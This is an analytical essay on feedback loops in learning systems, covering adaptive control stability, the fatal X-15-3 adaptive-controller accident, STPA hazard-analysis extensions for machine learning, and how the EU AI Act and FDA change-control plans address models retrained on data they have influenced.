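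Since the 1950s, control engineers have studied machines that learn while operating. An adaptive controller monitors its own performance and adjusts its settings to improve it. Aircraft designers wanted such controllers because an aircraft responds very differently to its controls at different speeds and altitudes. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes an early method called the MIT rule, which changes each setting in the direction that reduces the gap between the controlled system's actual and desired behaviour. Engineers soon found that the method could become unstable, especially when the lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting was long enough. Over the next two decades, they developed rules with proofs of stability.

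A machine with one variable is enough to show how such a proof works. Let y be its distance from its target. Left alone, y grows at the rate ay, where a is a positive number that the engineers don't know. The controller pushes back with strength θ, so y changes at the rate

(a − θ)y,

and it shrinks only if θ is greater than a. The engineers program the controller to raise θ at the rate ky², where k is a positive constant, so θ keeps rising until the machine is on target. To prove that this works, they follow the quantity

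V = y²/2 + (θ − a − 1)²/(2k).

The first term measures how far the machine is from its target, and the second measures how far θ is from a + 1, a strength that would be enough. The first term changes at the rate (a − θ)y² and the second at the rate (θ − a − 1)y². The two rates add up to −y², so V falls whenever the machine is off target. Therefore neither y nor θ can grow without limit, and y eventually shrinks to zero.

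The calculation for the second term treats a as a constant. If a rises while θ is still too low, V gains an extra positive term and may increase. The engineers then lose their guarantee of stability, though the machine may remain stable.

Now suppose that operators run the machine harder because it has a strong controller, so that a = a₀ + bθ, where a₀ is positive. The distance from the target then changes at the rate

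(a₀ − (1 − b)θ)y.

When b is below 1, a similar proof works, but θ must exceed a₀/(1 − b) instead of a₀. When b is 1, no value of θ is large enough. When b is above 1, every increase in θ drives the machine away from its target faster, and the controller then increases θ again. The forklift driver example has the same limit of 1.

The published proofs rely on conditions that this machine no longer meets once b reaches 1. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes the matching conditions, which require that some controller setting would produce the desired behaviour. No setting does so when b is 1. *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs* lists three further conditions, one of which is that engineers know which direction the control moves the plant. A b above 1 reverses that direction. The paper gives the example of a lake whose fish have partly died off.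 A manager who responds to a poor catch by fishing harder will reduce the stock further, although the lake could have met the quota in the long run. The paper also quotes the view that most real plants violate the classical conditions.

Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. In the 1980s, engineers realized that even the rules with stability proofs could fail under outside disturbances or unmodelled dynamics (plant behaviour missing from the designers' equations). One remedy is to keep the learned settings within a fixed range. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proved that this prevents runaway growth in a plant with one variable, for a certain class of unmodelled dynamics. According to *Delay-Enabled Adaptive Learning of Time-Varying Parameters* (2026), other researchers have extended the theory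 to plants that change slowly.

Unpredictable change is harder to handle. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) combines a fast loop that keeps the plant stable with a slower one that learns to control it better. Its proof covers a linear plant with unknown but fixed parameters, and the paper leaves unpredictably varying plants to future work.

Adaptive control assumes that the plant responds to the controller in a way that is fixed, changes slowly, or stays within known limits. This could cover forklift drivers with a constant b below 1, but not drivers whose b jumps after each update because they hear that the new version is better.

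### The last flight of the X-15-3

The X-15-3, one of three American X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft, had an adaptive control system called the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the system raised its gain (how strongly it corrected errors) until the controls were on the verge of instability and began to oscillate slightly. It then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. Engineers therefore didn't need to know the aircraft's aerodynamics precisely in advance.

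The X-15-3 flew 65 times with this system, and NASA considered it superior to the two aircraft with fixed gains for flights out of the atmosphere. But on two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch control was using all their available movement. Large signals also hid the small oscillation that the system was monitoring, so the system raised the gain when it should have lowered it.

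On 15 November 1967, the aircraft broke up in flight and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the sequence in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. A minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Shortly after the disturbance ended, Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin about half a minute later, upside down and diving. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft began to break up.

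Barshi and colleagues conclude that these oscillations produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. NASA's earlier report also describes a loss of control immediately after the spin, when demands on one axis left no control for the other. But the adaptive system was only the last of several causes. Nobody had required environmental tests of the experimental equipment that caused the arcing. Ground controllers kept telling Adams that the flight looked good despite signs of malfunction. Barshi and colleagues think the aircraft would very likely have been recoverable if the controllers had aborted the mission. The oscillations would probably not have occurred if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control.

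Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, put more emphasis on the controller. They simulated the flight in 2008 and found that a modern adaptive controller recovered from conditions in which their copy of the MH-96 failed. But they had no recorded flight data, and they modelled the electrical disturbance as one control surface suddenly losing 80 per cent of its effectiveness. Their simulated aircraft also never recovered from the spin, although the real one did. The simulation is good evidence that controllers have improved, but weak evidence that a better one would have saved Adams.

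The X-15 crash was a failure of adaptation but not a case of performative feedback, because the controller's learning did not change how the air behaved. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident involving the loss of crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

### How STPA covers adaptation

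STPA's defenders can fairly object that the method already allows for a changing environment. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) presents it as a way to find causes that fault trees overlook, including flawed requirements and harmful interactions between parts that work as intended. According to Diemert and Weber, one of STPA's essential ideas is that a hazard can arise because a component or the environment has adapted. Training slides published by IPA, a Japanese government agency for information technology, reproduce Leveson's checklist of causes, which includes changes in the process and incorrect adaptation of the controller. The method also covers organizations, and *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) has chapters on social and organizational analysis and on early indicators of rising risk.

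In the warehouse, a careful STPA analyst would put the drivers and the retraining team in the control diagram along with the warning system. The analyst could then identify two dangerous loops. Drivers take more risks because their process model is too optimistic, and the retraining team makes the model warn less often because heeded warnings appear in its records as false alarms. The analyst would probably recommend that the company monitor speeds and record why each warning ended without an accident, neither of which would follow from a fault tree of failed parts.

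STPA does not by itself show whether b is 0.5 or 0.9. Leveson (2003) came closest to filling this gap in an analysis of a public water system. The usual STPA models described static structure, such as equipment, procedures and management controls. Leveson added system dynamics models, which simulate how quantities influence one another over time. Such a model can represent drivers' growing confidence and calculate its eventual effect. But the analyst still has to supply the strength of each influence, and guessing that b is 0.5 when it is 0.9 would underestimate the warehouse's accidents fivefold.

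### Three extensions for systems that learn

Researchers have since adapted STPA to systems that change after deployment. Most earlier applications to machine learning covered only the finished system in operation. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers and listed only two that also modelled the development process. The paper's extension, DeepSTPA, adds control loops for preparing data and for training, evaluating and deploying a model. It also divides the model into its layers, so that analysts can look for causes inside it. DeepSTPA treats development as a spiral, in which data from an existing model's operation may train the next one, so the diagram can include the path from the drivers' behaviour back to the retrained model.

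Diemert and Weber's extension covers systems that adjust themselves without a development team. Analysts separate the part that performs the task from the part that adapts it, and look for unsafe behaviour in both. They also classify each adaptation by when engineers can establish that it is safe. Some are safe in all conditions, some only in certain conditions, and some need a safety assessment while the system is running. The warehouse's new warning setting would be in the second group if it were safe only below a certain speed.

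Their reference diagram, however, assumes that effectors, the components that carry out adaptations, "are not able to directly influence the environment". Analysts can still trace an indirect influence through the part of the system that does the work, and they may include aspects of the environment among the processes it controls. But the standard diagram has no arrow for an adaptation that changes users' behaviour, so analysts have to think of that possibility themselves.

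Rismani and colleagues' Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE) goes furthest in including people. Analysts draw boundaries around a system's development and use instead of around its model. They also allow a component's role to change. For example, a sepsis alert for premature babies normally advises doctors, but it becomes their controller if the hospital requires them to follow it. PHASE adds a category of accident causes in which retraining, updates or wider use outpace the existing safeguards. Both of the warehouse's loops would fit this category.

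The tests of these extensions mostly show that analysts can use them. Diemert and Weber applied their extension to a toy water heater, a wireless sensor network and an underwater vehicle. For the vehicle, they identified 3 hazards, 45 unsafe commands and 60 ways accidents could arise, and proposed 50 safety measures. They did not test whether other analysts would produce the same list, or whether their extension finds more than ordinary STPA. They point out that it is hard to know whether any such method finds all the causes of a hazard without following real systems over their lifetimes.

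Qi and colleagues compared DeepSTPA with ordinary STPA on an emergency braking system that learned by trial and error. They rated the hazards identified by DeepSTPA as comprehensive and those from ordinary STPA as partial, but rated DeepSTPA as more costly and difficult. These were the researchers' own judgements, and they did not check either list of hazards against accidents. An analysis with more loops also naturally produces a longer list. The extra causes they describe, such as an incomplete reward function or a poorly chosen training setting, are mistakes by developers, whereas accidents in the warehouse can rise without any such mistake.

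Rismani and colleagues developed PHASE through three case studies: the sepsis alert, a program that learns how much insulin to give people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They then refined it in a pilot with graduate students. They acknowledge that the results depend on the analysts' values and assumptions, and that three cases cannot represent all AI systems. The cases are good evidence that people can apply STPA's concepts to very different kinds of model, but they don't show that doing so prevents harm.

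### From naming a loop to estimating its strength

All three extensions can help analysts name a feedback loop, but the researchers did not estimate how strong any loop was. This is a serious gap when someone has to decide whether a system is safe enough, because a loop that adds 5 per cent to the accident rate looks the same in a control diagram as one that multiplies it by ten. The gap is understandable, because analysts often do this work before there are any users to observe, and even an experienced analyst could not work out from a diagram how much bolder forklift drivers will become.

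STPA could identify which loops to measure, and a staggered or randomized introduction could then estimate their strength. If the warehouse's engineers found that b lay between 0.3 and 0.6, they could replace the single figure of 0.1 accidents per 1,000 hours with a range of 0.14 to 0.25, provided the miss rate stayed at 1 per cent. If the range for b extended to 1 or beyond, they could not give an upper limit for the accident rate until they had weakened the loop, for example by mechanically limiting the trucks' speed.

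The engineers could also turn the estimate into an operating condition. If b is no higher than 0.6, drivers should never average more than 25 dangerous situations per 1,000 hours. If the count rises above that by more than chance would explain, either b is higher than the engineers thought or something else in the warehouse has changed, and the certified accident rate no longer applies. After each retraining, they would need to check the miss rate and estimate b again.

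## Laws for systems that keep learning after release

A safety assessment made before release can go out of date when the system changes the data it later learns from. Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to reduce such feedback loops but gives no test for detecting them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software, instead lets a device maker get future updates approved in advance if the maker commits to testing each of them.

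### What Article 15(4) requires

The AI Act puts most of its duties on the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm White & Case, lists the high-risk areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Credit scoring counts as high-risk under essential services. Many medical devices also count as high-risk because EU safety law already covers them as products. The list does not include video ranking, so Article 15(4) would not apply to the video site, even if its feedback were strong.

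Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system that will "continue to learn" after release must design it to prevent "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", or at least to limit that risk "as far as possible". The provider must also address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the EU's July 2026 amendments did not change this passage.

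### Does periodic retraining count?

A bank that refits its credit model every quarter might say that the model doesn't continue to learn, because it stays fixed until staff replace it. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also interpret the passage as covering only online learning, in which a system updates itself while in use. Feedback loops in other systems might still fall under Article 15(1), which requires consistent accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life.

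Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, reads the rule more broadly. Its *Robustness guideline* (2025) applies the rule both to systems that learn automatically and to those that learn "in a programmed manner through data collection", with progressive updates. The guideline is not binding, and no court has considered either reading.

The wording gives the narrow reading some support. The Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and its recitals explain adaptiveness as the ability to change while in use. But the narrow reading makes little sense as a way to control feedback, because the mathematics of retraining is the same whether a program or an employee starts each round. A bank could escape the duty by having an employee start the retraining every three months. Nearly all the loops that researchers have studied in lending, policing and hospitals involve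 periodic retraining, so Article 15(4) would cover few of them under the narrow reading.

The Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, and these could favour one reading, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. On either reading, the passage does not cover a model that is never retrained. The radiotherapy model did all its harm in a single deployment, when its use took treatment away from the patients who would have benefited from it.

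### Biased outputs and future inputs

The Act does not define bias. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, a student thesis (Deman, 2026), quotes the European Commission's 2021 definition of algorithmic bias as systematic and repeatable errors that create unfair outcomes. A self-fulfilling prediction may contain no error. If the bank that raised its interest rate settles on a predicted risk of 12 per cent, and 12 per cent of the group then default, the prediction is correct, although only 10 per cent would have defaulted at the old rate.

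If the bank treats protected groups alike, this output is hard to call biased in either the statistical or the legal sense. A regulator could point to the word "possibly", which seems to require precautions before anyone has proved bias. Article 9, which requires providers to manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, may be a better basis for action because it doesn't depend on the prediction being wrong.

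The word "input" causes another difficulty. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act's first chapter, defines input data as what a system uses to produce an output, and training data as what developers use to fit its parameters. When the bank scores an application, the applicant's income is input data. Whether the applicant later defaults can only be training data, because the bank doesn't know it yet. Taken literally, the passage would cover applicants who change their features in response to the model but not borrowers whom the model pushes into default. Lawmakers probably didn't mean this, since a rule about learning systems must cover what they learn from. Article 10 also helps, because it requires providers to examine their training data for harmful biases, especially where outputs influence future inputs, and it is not limited to systems that continue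 to learn.

Deman finds a further gap concerning what the thesis calls emergent bias, which arises when several AI systems interact. For example, a hospital's kidney model can distort the data for the hospital's mortality model, even if neither model affects its own data much. Article 15(4) requires resilience to errors from interaction with "other systems", but its passage on feedback loops appears to be written for a single system.

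### What would show compliance

Nolte and colleagues criticize the article's vague terms. "As far as possible" sets no limit that a regulator could check, and the text doesn't require the provider to estimate the feedback coefficient b or to compare the system with anything. One could argue in defense that no single test would suit both a bank and a hospital, and that the law leaves such details to technical standards.

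The published advice focuses on performance. *Article 15*, a checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, asks for accuracy measurements, stress tests and an alert when performance drops. But a self-fulfilling model can do harm while its accuracy holds steady or rises, so the alert might never be triggered. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* has a section on preventing biased feedback loops, with a hiring assistant as its example. For evaluating robustness in general, it refers providers to existing international standards.

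One of AESIA's examples, a system that detects false complaints, can illustrate what better evidence would look like. AESIA considers labelling a true complaint as false especially serious, because nobody will then deal with the complaint properly. Suppose an authority receives 1,000 complaints, of which 100 are false. The system flags 150 complaints, 80 false and 70 true. If staff close every flagged complaint without investigating and record it as false, all 150 flags will look correct in the records. The next model will learn to flag more complaints like the 70 true ones.

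No accuracy test on these records can reveal the problem. If staff instead investigated a random 30 of the flagged complaints, they would expect to find about 14 true. The provider could then correct the training data and show a regulator how much the correction changed the next model. A lender could make a similar case with a randomized comparison of interest rates, as could a hospital with a hold-out set where that is ethical.

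The Act's rules on record-keeping only partly support such checks. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and providers must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A lender that kept them for only six months would delete most predictions before it knew whether the borrowers had repaid. Providers must also have a quality management system that includes procedures for handling data, but the text refers to operations performed before, and for the purpose of, release. It does not clearly cover data that a provider collects afterwards for retraining.

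### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, in which they collect and review experience from actual use so that they can correct problems. According to Recital 155, this is key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. In principle, monitoring could supply the evidence that Article 15(4) doesn't specify. For example, a provider could compare places that adopted its system at different times and repeat the comparison after each update.

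The provider often lacks the necessary data. The vendor of a hospital model may see its predictions but not which patients doctors treated as a result. The recital also excludes the sensitive operational data of law enforcement agencies. Such data could expose investigations, but a vendor of police software may need to know where officers went in order to correct for it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the monitoring rules to make them more flexible. The Commission was originally going to impose a common template for monitoring plans, but it must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The Commission could use that guidance to ask providers to record how people act on predictions, but the amendment does not require this.

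The amendment also allows more organizations to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". An employer could use such data to check whether a hiring tool's rejections were distorting its later training data, but the provision does not require this check.

### The timetable and the missing standards

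Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment took effect six days earlier and postponed it. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas, such as credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Union cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

The duty to monitor is in a chapter of the Act that the amendment did not postpone. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed chapter, so the duty probably has little legal effect until those rules apply.

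A provider that follows an officially recognized standard is presumed to comply. The main standard for this purpose, prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness, was still in development when AESIA revised its guideline in December 2025. White & Case reported in July 2026 that many of the relevant standards, guidelines and assessment procedures were unfinished. If the final standard requires only accuracy over time, a provider could be presumed to comply without testing for feedback.

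Systems released before the new dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Retraining the same model on new records arguably doesn't change its design. A private lender that released a credit model in November 2027 might therefore keep retraining it for years without having to comply with Article 15(4).

The rules for products are even less certain. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people well enough to replace parts of the AI Act, possibly including Article 15. The amendment also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. If the warehouse's forklift warnings count as high-risk, they would instead come under requirements that the Commission must add to the machinery rules by August 2028.

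### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally has to submit a new application to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that regularly retrains its software may therefore have to apply repeatedly. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission. The FDA finalized its guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

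A plan has three parts. The first describes the intended changes, such as retraining a sepsis model on data from new hospitals. These changes must keep the device within its intended use. The second is a modification protocol, which sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate it and release the update. It also gives the criteria each new version must meet. The third is an impact assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others.

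Supporters can reasonably say that this gives makers a quick way to repair an ageing model and requires them to choose their tests before they see the results. The main worry is that the FDA approves a method without seeing the data future versions will learn from.

The source of the test data determines whether the tests would catch data altered by the device. In the earlier hospital example, alerts cut deaths among patients with a blood marker from 40 per cent to 10 per cent, the same rate as for other patients. The retrained model therefore gave everyone a 10 per cent risk and stopped the alerts. The table shows each model's average squared error, assuming equal numbers of patients with and without the marker.

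| Test data | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Collected while the alerts were in use | 0.135 | 0.090 |
| Collected before the alerts | 0.165 | 0.210 |

The retrained model looks clearly better on recent data, so a maker could release it in good faith. The standard practice of keeping test data separate from training data does not help if the device has influenced both.

A plan that also set a minimum share of deaths that the model must flag would block this update, because the retrained model flags nobody. An update that removed alerts for only some patients might still pass. Testing on records from before the alerts would reveal the problem, but those records become less representative as patients and treatments change. The more lasting solution is to record who was treated and test predictions under a stated treatment policy. A maker could include these steps in its modification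 protocol, and the FDA could insist on them, but the plan's standard parts do not require them.

### Planned changes under the AI Act

The AI Act also allows for planned changes, so the two sets of rules are more alike than their wording suggests. A change that alters a system's compliance or purpose normally counts as a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned in its initial assessment do not count, but the provider must describe them in the instructions for use. A bank could therefore include quarterly retraining in its first assessment and avoid a new one each quarter.

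These laws differ in who checks the plan. The FDA reviews a device maker's plan before approving it. Under the AI Act, outside assessors examine many medical devices, but among the systems in the listed areas, only biometric ones may need an outside assessment. A bank assesses its own credit model, so the first outsider to question its plan for feedback may be a regulator, after harm has already occurred.

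Article 15(4) does not apply until December 2027, so no regulator can have enforced it yet. There also seems to be no public case of the FDA acting against a maker for retraining a model on data that the maker's own device had altered. Such a case would be difficult to bring. The FDA can act against a maker that departs from its approved plan, but a maker could follow its plan, pass every test in it and still release the model that stops the alerts.
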